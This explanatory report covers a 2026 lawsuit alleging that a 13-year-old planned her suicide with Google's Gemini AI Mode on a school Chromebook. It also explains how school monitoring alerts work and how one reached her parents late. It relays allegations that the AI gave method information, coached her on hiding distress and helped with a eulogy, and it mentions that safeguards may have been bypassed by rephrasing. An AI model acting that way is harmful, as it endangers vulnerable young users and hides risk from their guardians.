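# School monitoring software in the 2026 lawsuit over a 13-year-old's suicide planning with Google's Gemini

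## What school monitoring software is and how an alert reaches a parent

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl sued Google, alleging that she had used its Gemini AI on a school-issued computer to plan her suicide and her funeral, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). The complaint calls her Emma, and no court has ruled on its claims. In the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers allege that Google's products did not alert her school or her parents. They say her parents learned of the danger because the school's monitoring software sent an alert and the person who received it told them.

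Anyone in the United States who is thinking of suicide, or who is worried about someone else, can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, at any hour.

School monitoring software scans what students write, search for or view on school accounts and devices for signs of danger. A flag is the software's mark on text or activity that it identifies as a possible danger. An alert is a message about the flag to someone who could act on it, such as a counselor or a parent. Alerts identify the student and the flagged content, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a Washington think tank that studied these systems after many districts hurriedly adopted them during the COVID-19 pandemic. The better-known products include Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Securly, Lightspeed and ManagedMethods, which are all listed in guidance to members from NBCC (2025), a certification body for counselors.

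### School laptops, school accounts and two ways to reach Gemini

A Chromebook is an inexpensive laptop that runs Google's ChromeOS, an operating system built around the Chrome web browser. A school that hands out Chromebooks usually also gives each student a school Google account with email (Gmail), a word processor (Google Docs) and file storage (Google Drive). The school's administrators control both the laptop and the account. They decide which Google services students can open and which add-ons the browser must run, and those settings still apply when a student takes the laptop home. The account works on other computers too, so a student can sign in on a family computer and open the same documents.

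Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of AI models and a stand-alone chatbot app that runs on them. School administrators could already switch off the app for students. AI Mode also runs on Gemini models, but it is a separate feature of Google Search that lets a student type a question into the search page and continue in a back-and-forth conversation. Emma's lawyers say she used AI Mode and never went looking for it, because it appeared one day in her search results. They also say her parents did not know she had any access to Gemini.

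### Where the software looks

Monitoring products get at student activity by different routes, and the route determines what a product can find.

Some monitoring software connects to the school's Google accounts. An administrator gives the vendor permission, and the vendor's computers then read email and files directly from Google's servers. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a 2021 study that used data from the monitoring company Bark, gives as examples an email to a friend from a school address and a conversation over Google Drive. Because the software connects to the account, it works whatever device the student uses, including personal devices, according to District Administration, a magazine for school leaders. It can read a document like the one Emma wrote. It generally can't read a conversation with a chatbot on a web page, since the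 student never saves it as a file or sends it as an email, and it can't read anything in a private account.

A browser extension is a small program that the administrator adds to Chrome and that students cannot remove. It can read the addresses of the pages a student opens and the words the student searches for, and some extensions also read the text on the page. An extension is therefore better placed than an account connection to read an AI Mode conversation, although whether a particular product does so depends on how its maker built it. The extension does not cover phones, or browsers where the school has not installed it. Some vendors install a program on the device itself, which does similar monitoring and can also cover activity outside the browser.

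The oldest route is the network filter, a machine or online service that the laptop's internet traffic passes through. It checks each requested address against lists of forbidden sites and blocks any that match. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a basic filter can read the name of the site and little else, unless the school has set up its laptops to let the filter decrypt the traffic. This is a serious limit for monitoring AI Mode, which is part of Google's search site, because a filter that reads only site names can't distinguish a homework search from an hour of conversation about suicide. A filter on the school's network also can't monitor a laptop outside the building unless the school routes the laptop's traffic back through it.

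Filters mainly block content, and blocking alone doesn't alert an adult when a student is in trouble. It can even keep students from finding help. In EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025), students said that AI tools at their schools had blocked the website of the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention service for LGBTQ young people.

### What federal law requires

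Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, schools that accept federal discounts on their internet service must filter out obscene images, child sexual abuse material and, on computers that minors use, other images harmful to minors. They must also adopt an internet safety policy that includes monitoring what minors do online, but the act explicitly does not require tracking the internet use of an identifiable person. Nor does it require schools to scan students' writing for signs of suicide risk or anyone to call a parent.

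Districts therefore choose whether to use software that scans students' writing. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, draw the same distinction between the two and call monitoring the more invasive, because it traces flagged content to a named student and passes it to school staff. Privacy law can permit monitoring. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the main federal law on student records, lets schools give identifiable student data to contractors who do work that school staff would otherwise do. It also permits disclosure in a health or safety emergency, as Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) explain in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. The federal law that requires parental consent before companies collect a child's data online covers only children under 13. States can set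 stricter limits. A 2022 Minnesota law bars schools and vendors from accessing students' activity on school-issued devices, including web browsing, with exceptions that include responding to an imminent threat.

### The companies, and how many students they watch

Most of what outsiders know about the industry as a whole comes from a July 2025 study by O'Daffer and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They searched a database of government purchasing records and an index of education products and found 169 candidate companies. They kept the 14 that monitor students' communications, social media or browsing and link alerts to individual students. Two coders then reviewed each company's website, using material collected between February and June 2024, and resolved every disagreement.

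| What the company's website reports | Companies, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring at all hours, outside school as well as in it | 12 (86%) |
| AI that flags student activity | 10 (71%) |
| Alerts after hours to staff whom the school has named | 10 (71%) |
| A human team that reviews automated flags | 6 (43%) |
| A platform where parents can view their child's alerts | 6 (43%) |
| Contacting police after hours "as needed" | 2 (14%) |

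The 71 percent is probably an undercount, because all 14 companies automate their flagging and the four outside that figure did not explain how. The 43 percent may also be low, since a company may employ reviewers without advertising them. Both figures come from company websites from the first half of 2024, and O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge that websites are marketing. Still, the gap between the figures is wide, and as far as a school could tell from the websites, many of these companies have no person look at a flag before it reaches a staff member's inbox.

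O'Daffer and colleagues found no current public data on how common school monitoring software is, so the best evidence comes from surveys. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, polled nationally representative samples of teachers, students and parents between June and August 2025. In its report *Hand in Hand*, 89 percent of teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 87 percent of high-school students said their school monitors students' online activity. The teachers' figure has barely changed in four years.

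Those numbers are roughly an upper limit on how common scanning for suicide risk is. The survey's definition of monitoring includes login records and tools that let teachers watch screens during lessons, so a school can count as monitoring its students without scanning for suicide risk. Vendors' customer counts have the same problem. *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside* (Komando, 2026) puts GoGuardian's reach at about 27 million students, but GoGuardian also sells filters and classroom tools, so that figure may include children whose writing it doesn't check for signs of self-harm.

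Twelve of the 14 companies advertised monitoring around the clock, but only 39 percent of the surveyed teachers at monitoring schools said theirs continues outside school hours, and 50 percent said it runs only during school hours. Some of those teachers may not know what their district bought. Others presumably work in districts that bought round-the-clock monitoring but turned it off outside school hours, or never arranged for anyone to answer alerts at night.

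### One alert, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a ninth-grader named Dana opens a Google Doc on her school Chromebook at 9:40 on a Thursday night and writes a goodbye letter to her friends. Seven things have to go right for someone to be sitting beside her by 10:30. If each had a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed a little less than half the time. The 90% figure is also hypothetical, but it shows how small chances of failure add up, which is why this section takes the steps one by one.

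The software can scan Dana's letter because it is in her school account. Most products would not have scanned it if she had typed it into her own phone. In the study by O'Daffer and colleagues, five of the 14 companies reported any monitoring of student-owned phones, and six reported any monitoring of personal accounts.

Then the software has to flag the letter. Older products look for words on a list, while newer ones use AI models to judge whether a passage suggests danger. A letter that says goodbye without any of the expected words may pass unmarked. Dana would then be a missed case, meaning a student in danger for whom the software raised an alert too late or not at all. The opposite error is a false alarm, an alert about a student who is not in danger. To avoid false alarms, students in one district whose staff described their system in EdTech Magazine (2025) add a note when they copy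 song lyrics into a document, asking the software not to flag them. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring software for suicide risk in schools* warns that biased algorithms can produce both kinds of error for particular groups of students, and adds that there is too little data to judge how well the tools identify students at risk.

If there is a human reviewer, the flag goes to them next. Dana's reviewer, who works for the vendor, reads the letter at 9:50 and marks it urgent. Some districts review alerts themselves. The district in EdTech Magazine can receive more than 2,000 alerts in an average week. Its IT staff could not keep up, so it hired a full-time technician to look at every alert, which leaves about 72 seconds for each in a 40-hour week. A tired reviewer can dismiss a real letter as fiction, and one who works office hours will not open Dana's until Friday. If nobody reviews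 alerts, they go out immediately, including those triggered by song lyrics.

The alert goes to whoever is on the escalation list, which sets out who at the school receives alerts, in what order and at what hours. Dana's school has named a counselor for the daytime and an assistant principal, reached by phone, for the night. This step is technically simple and easy to neglect. People change jobs, and if nobody updates the list, alerts keep going to the old address. Emma's lawyers say that hers went to a counselor who had left the school. If the list has only an email address for the evening, a missed alert is harder to notice because the system records it as sent.

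The assistant principal now has to read the message and decide what to do, which takes time that schools often lack. Talmage Clubbs, who directs counseling services for a Missouri district, said that alerts took up about a quarter of his working hours and about a third of other counselors' time, as Reason reported in *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides* (2024). The decision also takes judgment. The same article describes a guidance counselor who felt she had no choice but to send the police to a girl's home, and a late-night police visit affects a family differently from a phone call.

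Dana's assistant principal calls her mother. The call works only if the school has the right number and her mother picks up and believes what she hears. She may never have heard of the software. In the Center for Democracy & Technology survey, only half of parents said their child's school monitors online activity, and a quarter were unsure. Six companies offer parent platforms that can shorten this step if the school provides one and the parent has signed up. Apps that parents buy for a child's phone bypass the school. MMGuardian, the subject of *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, sends its warnings straight to the parent's phone, though no independent researchers have validated them.

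Even then, nobody is with Dana. Her mother is on a night shift forty minutes away, so she calls Dana's older brother, who is downstairs, and he goes up and stays with Dana. A parent who works nights and lives alone with a child would have nobody at home to call. On Friday morning the family needs someone trained to talk to Dana, and the software cannot provide that person. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a 2023 report on these tools for the research organization RAND, told reporters that where schools lack mental health counselors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention" (The Independent).

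## The "Funeral" document: how Emma's parents were alerted

The alert about Emma took much the same route as the one about Dana, but Emma's lawyers say the person who received it had left the school nine months earlier. News reports describe that step differently. Everything public about the alert comes from the family's complaint, their lawyers' press release or journalists who drew on them, and no court has tested it.

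### From the first search to the alert

According to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, Emma came across AI Mode in the autumn of 2025 while using Google Search on her school Chromebook. At first she asked it mostly about schoolwork. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but AI Mode was part of the search page. Her lawyers say she began using it heavily in December. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night and as soon as she woke up. The lawyers say she had no history of mental illness before December, and that over those months she became convinced she had several severe psychological disorders and began to plan her death.

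On Friday, February 13, Emma started a Google document titled "Funeral." She came back to it over the next month with Gemini's help, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), which summarizes the complaint. The lawyers say Gemini advised her on a eulogy and suggested quotes and songs.

On Tuesday, March 17, the school's monitoring software flagged the document and sent an alert. Emma's parents then received a warning that she was in "imminent danger." Her mother, who was away from home that evening, logged into Emma's school account and watched her write a suicide note. Emma's father stepped in, and her parents immediately took her for an emergency psychiatric evaluation. She now goes to therapy weekly, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

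Her mother could watch because Google Docs saves text as it is typed and shows it almost immediately to anyone else who has the document open. She needed only the login for Emma's account, though many parents don't know their child's school password. Watching the document did not involve the monitoring software, but it may have mattered as much as the alert because it showed her mother what Emma was doing at that moment.

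It isn't clear whether Emma was writing the note in "Funeral" or in a separate document. Either way, she was still writing after the alert went out, so the software must have reacted to something she had typed earlier, perhaps the opening lines of the note.

### The 32 days between document and alert

The document, created on February 13, was 32 days old when the software flagged it on March 17. The software's own delay is unknown because it began when Emma typed the text that triggered the flag, and neither that text nor its date is public.

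The document may at first have contained little beyond its title, some quotes and a list of songs. Students write about funerals in history essays and short stories, and after a grandparent dies, so software that sent an alert about every such document would give a counselor far too many false alarms. If Emma added an explicit statement about suicide only on March 17, the software may have flagged it within minutes.

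If the explicit statement was already in the document in February, the software performed much worse, because it had access to a child's plans for weeks and raised no alert. The cause might have been poor detection or a setting. Some products may not recheck a document after every edit, and a school can switch on document scanning partway through the year.

If the lawyers are right about who was receiving the alerts, the software may have flagged "Funeral" in February, sent the alert to someone who didn't read it, and flagged the document again on March 17. The public accounts mention only one flag, but that doesn't rule out an earlier one that nobody told the family about.

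The document's version history and the alert itself could settle the question. Google Docs' version history shows what a document contained at earlier times, and an alert normally identifies the text that the software flagged. Anyone with both could see how long before the alert Emma wrote that text.

Until then, the 32 days show only that, if the dates are right, a document called "Funeral" was in a 13-year-old's school account for a month before it led any adult to her. The warning reached her parents very late in the crisis, on an evening when she was writing a suicide note, between 11 and 15 weeks after her heavy use of AI Mode began. According to the *Times*, she had also searched for what a suicide note is. Software that monitors search terms might have flagged that search, but neither the date of the search nor the type of software her school used is public.

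### Who warned her parents

The EdTech Law Center and its co-counsel say in their press release that a former counselor warned Emma's parents. The counselor had left Emma's school nine months earlier but was "still receiving alerts from the school's misconfigured third-party monitoring software."

According to news reports, the school alerted Emma's parents. AFP, in a story carried by The New Indian Express, wrote that the school notified them after the software flagged the document. The *Times* wrote that the school sent them a message. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026), a Bloomberg report, also states that the school notified them. Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint states that the alert let school staff intervene, and does not mention the former counselor.

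The three news organizations that say the school notified Emma's parents were all covering the same complaint, so their agreement is some evidence of how the lawyers worded it but almost none of what happened on March 17. The lawyers' press release is more specific, and its detail about the former counselor does little to help a case against Google, so it is hard to see why they would invent it. Reporters might naturally shorten a complicated story to "the school notified her parents."

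Both versions could be true. A counselor who had left the job nine months earlier probably no longer had access to the school's list of parents' phone numbers, so the quickest way to help might have been to call a former colleague, who then messaged the parents. Or the counselor may have moved to another school in the same district, and a reporter could reasonably describe a warning from the counselor as coming from the school. Both explanations are guesses, but the phrase "imminent danger" appears in both the press release and the *Times* report, which suggests that they describe the same warning.

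The former counselor most likely received the alert and started the chain that led to the parents. For judging the school's system, it matters more whether a current employee also received it. If current staff got the same alert and were already acting on it, the former counselor was an unintended backup. If they didn't, the school had no working way to learn about Emma that evening. The complaint, case 26CV507724 in Santa Clara County, can only allege an answer. The software's delivery log would be better evidence, since it should list every address and phone number the software sent the alert to, with the times.

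### What "misconfigured" could mean

The lawyers don't explain the word in their press release, so any reading of it is an inference from how escalation lists generally work.

The simplest explanation is that nobody removed the counselor's name from the alert list. The counselor probably left at the end of the previous school year, since mid-June is nine months before mid-March. Schools update their student rosters every summer, often automatically, but an administrator may have entered the alert recipients by hand. In that case, a school could start the new year with an up-to-date student roster but still send every alert to the former counselor.

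An outdated name doesn't explain how the alert reached the counselor, though. Schools usually close a departing employee's email account. The school may have left this one open, or the list may have contained a personal email address or cell phone number, which would make sense for alerts at night. The counselor may also have moved within the district and kept the same account.

If the account was still open by mistake, that mistake partly made up for the school's failure to update the list. Closing the account is a routine job for an IT department, but if someone had done that without also updating the list, the alert might have gone to an inactive mailbox, and Emma could have been worse off.

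The mistake could also have been in the order of the list. Some schools send an alert to one person first and move to the next if nobody responds. The former counselor might have been the only, first or last name on the list. The school may also have had separate lists for the school day and for evenings, with only one out of date. The public accounts don't give the time of the flag, so it isn't clear which list would have applied.

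The error, whatever it was, probably affected other students. Unless the list was specific to Emma, the former counselor may have been receiving alerts about Emma's schoolmates since the previous summer. If nobody else was receiving them, current staff missed every one. Even if others were, the school was still sending named children's private writing to someone who no longer worked there. The emergency exception in federal student-privacy law might cover a single urgent disclosure, but it would be poorly suited to nine months of routine alerts.

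It is also unclear who made the mistake. Schools usually choose who receives alerts, but a vendor may set up the list for them or import it from another system. In their press release, the lawyers call the software misconfigured but don't blame the school or the vendor.

### Which steps worked

The table compares the allegations with the steps that Dana's alert had to go through. Where the accounts conflict, it follows the lawyers' version.

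| Step | What happened, as alleged | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The software can read the text | Emma wrote "Funeral" in Google Docs, in her school account | Worked as designed |
| The software flags it | It flagged the document on March 17 | Worked that day; any earlier failure is undocumented |
| A person reviews the flag | No public account mentions a reviewer | Undocumented |
| The alert reaches someone responsible | It went to a counselor who had left nine months before | Failed as designed; luck made up for it |
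| That person reads it and acts | The former counselor warned the parents | Luck, since the job had ended |
| The warning reaches a parent | Her mother got it and logged into the account | Worked; how the message reached her is undocumented |
| Someone gets to the child | Her father intervened | Worked, helped by circumstances at home |

On March 17, at least, the software worked as a school would hope, but what happened after it sent the alert depended on luck. The former employee who received the alert could reasonably have ignored it, thinking it was a glitch or that someone still working at the school had received it too. This person treated it as urgent anyway, but vendors and districts can't count on a former employee to do that.

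The family's circumstances also helped. Her mother was away, but the accounts suggest that her father was close enough to reach Emma quickly. The same alert could have led to a different outcome if her parents had been elsewhere, which is a reason to be careful about giving the alert all the credit.

If the news reports are right that current school staff warned the parents, only the fourth and fifth rows of the table would change, both for the better. The school would have had at least one working contact, and the former counselor's presence on the list would be a privacy problem and a sign that the list was poorly maintained.

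### The lawsuit and where it stands

The sources give two filing dates for the lawsuit. AFP, the *Times* and Bot Mutiny give Monday, November 2, while the lawyers' case page and press release give November 4. November 4 is most likely the day the case moved to federal court. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* dates the transfer to that Wednesday, and 凤凰网 reports that Google requested it. The file name of the complaint on the lawyers' website is consistent with this, since it includes the date November 4 and the kind of docket number that federal courts give to attachments.

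Lawyers call such a transfer removal. A defendant can generally remove a state lawsuit if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The case goes to the federal district that covers the original court, which for Santa Clara County is the Northern District of California. A company sued in its home state, as Google was, normally can't use this option, but some courts allow it if the company acts before it is formally served. That may be why Google acted within two days. The family had 30 days, until December 4, to object to the removal on this kind of ground. If they did, a federal judge will first have to decide which court should hear the case.

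The complaint contains eight claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. One concerns the design of Google's products and the other its failure to warn about them. Three are for negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, in the design, in the warnings and in general. Another is for fraudulent concealment, alleging that Google's leaders knew the Gemini model they released in December 2025 was dangerous and kept that from the public. The last two are for negligent infliction of emotional distress and for violating California's Companion Chatbot Law. The family wants damages and a court order requiring Google to change its conduct. Google says it is reviewing the claims.

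North Carolina, where Emma lives, does not recognize strict liability in product cases, so the first two claims probably depend on the court applying California law.

The chatbot claim relies on a California law that took effect in 2026. The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but it excludes some tools built for narrower purposes. Google can argue that AI Mode is a way to search the web, while the family can point to the thousands of messages a month. Even if the law applies, its main suicide-prevention requirement, as the legislature passed it in 2025, is that a company must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users in the chat, which includes referring them to crisis services. The law does not require the company to alert a parent or a school, so the family's complaint that Google's products never sent an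 alert has to rest mostly on the product-liability and negligence claims.

Google may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In July 2026 a federal judge said she would probably dismiss a different lawsuit, over the design of Chromebooks and Google's education tools, under Section 230, according to *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* (Dinzeo, 2026). Emma's lawyers can reply that Google's own model wrote the messages to Emma, an argument that would not be available in a case about ordinary websites.

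Bot Mutiny lists only Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc., as defendants. Because the school and the company that makes the monitoring software are not defendants, the court can decide the case without ruling on who misconfigured the alerts. The details may still come out, because both sides have reasons to ask for the records. The family could use the alert and the document's history to show what an adult was able to learn from Emma's writing while Google's products sent no warning. Google could use them to argue that the school could have stepped in sooner and shares the blame. In some cases, California law lets a jury assign part of the responsibility for emotional harm to parties that nobody has sued.

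AFP described the case as the first known lawsuit to accuse Google of negligence over AI built into Chromebooks. Within a month, on December 1, parents from eight states filed a separate suit against Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, according to News 12 Westchester's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). They want the court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products and are not asking for money.

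## Google's safeguards during the same months

Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search, which includes AI Mode. Her family alleges that she discussed suicide in AI Mode for months and that Google never warned anyone. Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, but that claim concerns what the software does within a conversation. Much of the family's complaint is about whether any adult received an alert and whether a parent or teacher could have read the messages later.

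### How she could still reach Gemini

The Admin console, the control panel that school administrators use, has a separate switch for the Gemini app. But administrators have complained that they could not disable AI Mode or AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot. One school administrator described the problem in *Feature Request*, a post on a Google discussion forum. The administrator had already blocked the Gemini app, and Google's support staff then confirmed in a long chat that no existing control could restrict AI Mode.

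Google was opening AI Mode to American Workspace accounts in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says AI Mode Rolling Out To Workspace Accounts*. Workspace is Google's package of services for organizations, and schools use an education edition of it. The Next Web reported that Google did not withhold AI Mode from education accounts. The family says Emma came across AI Mode in the autumn, which is consistent with these reports.

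Google's help pages explain only part of this. In December 2024, Google barred school users under 18 from Search Labs, its program for trying experimental features, but let those in the United States see some AI Overviews. In August 2026, Google still barred them from Search Labs and allowed AI Overviews for under-18s in some countries. Emma's heavy use fell between those dates, so both rules probably applied that winter. The Search Labs ban would have kept her out of AI Mode only while Google treated it as an experiment, and neither rule covers AI Mode as a regular part of Search.

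An administrator could have gone further and turned off the whole Search service for students, but even that would have left some AI in place. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, as it stood in July 2026, says that people whose service is off can still use AI Overviews and some other Search features, much as if they had signed out. It doesn't mention AI Mode. Turning the service off may also have kept Google from using a student's age, because Google then stops using information from the student's account.

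The remaining option was to block Google's search site. Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, which advises schools, described the difficulty to The Next Web: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" A Chromebook's browser can also block individual pages by address, so some schools may have found a partial workaround, but that is a lot to expect of a school that had already used the switch Google provided for Gemini.

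### What AI Mode did when she wrote about suicide

The family alleges that AI Mode gave Emma information when she asked about ways to end her life, and that it coached her on hiding her distress. She told it that she was planning her own funeral, according to the *Times*. She also asked it how to stop her addiction to asking AI questions, according to a press release from the EdTech Law Center and its co-counsel, which does not quote the answer.

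Google told AFP, in a story carried by The New Indian Express, that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. By mentioning such attempts, Google may be hinting at a defense that Emma rephrased her questions until she got answers, though it has not publicly said she did. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, responded that she "was able to keep going back over and over and over again" and that any safeguards were obviously insufficient.

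Liddell's answer is consistent with the safeguards sometimes working as Google designed them. AI Mode may have shown Emma a crisis line dozens of times or never, and it may have refused some questions and answered others. Nobody has published the conversations in full, so the public can't tell which of these happened, or whether the replies got worse as the conversations grew longer.

The closest independent evidence comes from *Google Search*, a 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. Its researchers tested AI Mode itself between May 19 and July 1, about two to three months after the alert about Emma. They sent 652 mental-health prompts across AI Overviews and AI Mode from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. They judged that 214 of the prompts to each feature called for a crisis line or a medical referral,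 and counted how often one appeared.

| Prompts that called for help | AI Overviews gave a referral | AI Mode gave a referral |
|---|---|---|
| All mental-health topics | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Signs of psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |

AI Mode included a referral in 96 percent of its replies to messages about suicidal thoughts, a much better result than the lawsuit suggests. At that rate, a student who wrote 50 such messages would get about 48 replies with a referral if the failures were random. Common Sense Media still gave Google's AI search features its lowest rating, "Unacceptable," mainly because failures in other tests were severe and common. AI Mode's successes were also uneven. When a tester wrote about feeling like a burden to their family, a possible indirect sign of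 suicidal thinking, it returned only a list of links of mixed quality.

The test can't show what Emma saw. The researchers used consumer accounts, not school accounts, and Google may have changed AI Mode between March and May. They tested single prompts and short sequences, while Emma allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month. They also counted whether a referral appeared, but a reply can include a crisis number and still be unsafe, for example by helping with a eulogy.

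AI Mode's behavior after a referral may matter more for Emma's case. Common Sense Media found that once a user had disclosed a crisis, AI Mode did not regularly hand the user over to a person or make them stop. A 13-year-old could see a crisis line number, ignore it and keep typing. This is close to what Liddell describes, and it would explain how Emma could have kept going for three months even if Google's safeguards were working. In the substance-use tests, the two AI features suggested talking to a trusted adult in only 2 of 60 searches.

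Google disputed the assessment, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. Google also told Common Sense Media that it had made changes in response to some of the prompts, but the researchers had not checked these changes before publishing.

The Gemini app did better on this point. Common Sense Media found that it tries to connect users with human help after they disclose a crisis and refuses to continue some harmful conversations. If the app already worked that way in the winter of 2025–26, Emma's school had blocked the Google chatbot with stronger safeguards but had no setting to turn off the one with weaker safeguards.

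Google made further changes to the app's protections in 2026, as KQED reported in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, wanted proof that chatbot developers use clinically validated guidelines and asked who decides what happens when a crisis arises. Changes to the app alone would not protect a student in Emma's position, because the app was the part of Gemini she couldn't open.

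In January 2026, while Emma was using AI Mode heavily, Google and the chatbot startup Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits that teenagers' families had filed. The settlement makes it harder for Google to argue that nobody there had considered the risk chatbots pose to teenagers, though it isn't an admission of fault.

### The KORA test of Gemini 3 Flash

The family's complaint cites tests of Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, to argue that Google knew its model was dangerous. The tests were run by KORA, an independent nonprofit research initiative that studies how safe AI models are for young people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the model handled teenagers' mental-health issues appropriately 7 percent of the time and scored 33 percent lower on safety than its predecessor. The lawyers add in their press release that it failed dozens of measures of how it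 handled young people's mental health and passed only three.

These are the family's versions of KORA's results, and Bot Mutiny notes that it did not verify the 7 percent. Neither Bot Mutiny nor the press release explains what KORA asked the model or what counted as an appropriate answer. The 7 percent might be the same result as the three passes, since three out of about 43 measures is 7 percent, but this is a guess. If it is right, 7 percent is the share of measures the model passed, not the share of troubled teenagers it would answer appropriately. A model could fail most measures by small margins and still give most of those teenagers an appropriate answer.

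The 33 percent figure is also ambiguous. If the earlier model had scored 60 out of 100, a score 33 percent lower would be about 40, and a score 33 points lower would be 27. Either would be a serious decline and would support the family's claim that Google released a less safe product than the one it already had.

Both accounts name the model, not AI Mode, which suggests that KORA tested the model directly, but neither account states this. The difference matters because AI Mode also draws on search results, and Google can add instructions and crisis messages to a product built on the model. Those additions could make AI Mode safer than the model alone, or they could fail in long conversations.

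KORA's 7 percent and Common Sense Media's 96 percent could both be correct, because they probably measure different things. Common Sense Media counted referrals in AI Mode, while KORA apparently judged whether whole answers were appropriate. A reply with a crisis line could pass Common Sense Media's test and fail KORA's.

The family alleges that chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin knew of the danger and released the model anyway, months ahead of schedule. KORA's test can help show that the model was unsafe, but because KORA ran it after the release, it can't show what Pichai and Brin knew beforehand. For that, the family would need Google's internal tests and messages.

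### No alert from Google

On the second issue, the complaint alleges that "[a]t no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind." Google's public reply doesn't contradict this. Its statement about safeguards concerns the conversation itself, and the company has not said that AI Mode could contact a school or a parent, let alone that it did. The two sides may therefore agree that Google sent no alert. They are more likely to argue in court about whether it should have, since California's chatbot law doesn't require such alerts.

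The phrase "Google's products" covers Google Docs as well as AI Mode. Emma wrote "Funeral" in Google Docs, so Google hosted the document that the school's monitoring software flagged on March 17. It isn't public whether Google's own systems had marked the document or the conversations as dangerous, or whether anyone at Google ever looked at them.

Sending an alert would have been harder for Google than the complaint implies. Google knows which school manages an account, but the school would have to tell it which counselor to contact and at what hours, which is the same escalation list that allegedly went wrong at Emma's school. If a school had turned the Search service off and its students were using Search as if signed out, Google might not have been able to connect a conversation to a student. Monitoring companies already have to solve these problems, however, so the problems don't show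 that Google couldn't have built an alert.

### Whether anyone could read the conversations afterwards

The lawyers allege that Google gives people with personal accounts complete records of their activity, including search history and fully formatted transcripts of conversations with its AI. They say Google "suppresses" this information for student accounts, so schools and parents can't find out how children are using the chatbot. News reports of Google's response to the lawsuit do not include an answer to this claim.

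Google's documentation supports part of it. On personal accounts, the Web & App Activity setting saves searches and other activity. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* says this setting is not available to school users under 18. A parent who logged into such an account, as Emma's mother did, would therefore not have had the usual place to look for saved activity.

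That leaves open whether Google kept the conversations. It might have saved nothing, which many parents would want from a company that serves children. It might also have kept records that students and schools couldn't see, as the word "suppresses" implies. The lawyers quote Emma's messages and say that she exchanged thousands of them a month, so they must have found a record. It may have come from the browser's history, a copy of data they requested from Google, or the Chromebook. They complain that students don't get "fully intact, formatted" transcripts, which suggests that this record was harder to read than a consumer's history.

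Google began to change this in November 2026, eight months after the alert, with a new setting called Search Services History. It can save students' searches and the AI's responses in their accounts, where students can review or delete them. Students can also turn the history off. Administrators can stop Google from saving Search history by turning off the Search service, but the help page describes no way for administrators or parents to read a student's history from their own accounts.

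A parent who has the child's password may now be able to read old conversations, provided the child hasn't deleted them. A teenager who is hiding her distress is likely to delete them, so the setting is of limited use as a safeguard. Common Sense Media objects on privacy grounds that the history is on by default and covers the activity and location of students under 18. Emma's lawyers want adults to see more of what students do, while Common Sense Media wants Google to collect less of it by default. Google could satisfy both by letting schools decide whether to keep records and who may open them.

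### Google's new policy for school accounts

On November 3, by most accounts one day after the family sued, Google announced that it would turn off Search and three Gemini products (the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom) for K-12 students until their schools turned them on. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that access would be "entirely off," which sounds stricter than the existing setting that leaves AI Overviews available. The change is due in 2027, but Google had not given a date when EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts* (2026) came out the day after the announcement.

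Schools can't turn Search back on without AI. If a school rejects the AI tools, its students see a message from the school saying that Search is unavailable, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026). Schools that turn Search on can choose between its existing AI features and a new one meant to help with schoolwork, the *Times* reported. Google hasn't publicly explained how the new feature would respond to a student who wrote about suicide.

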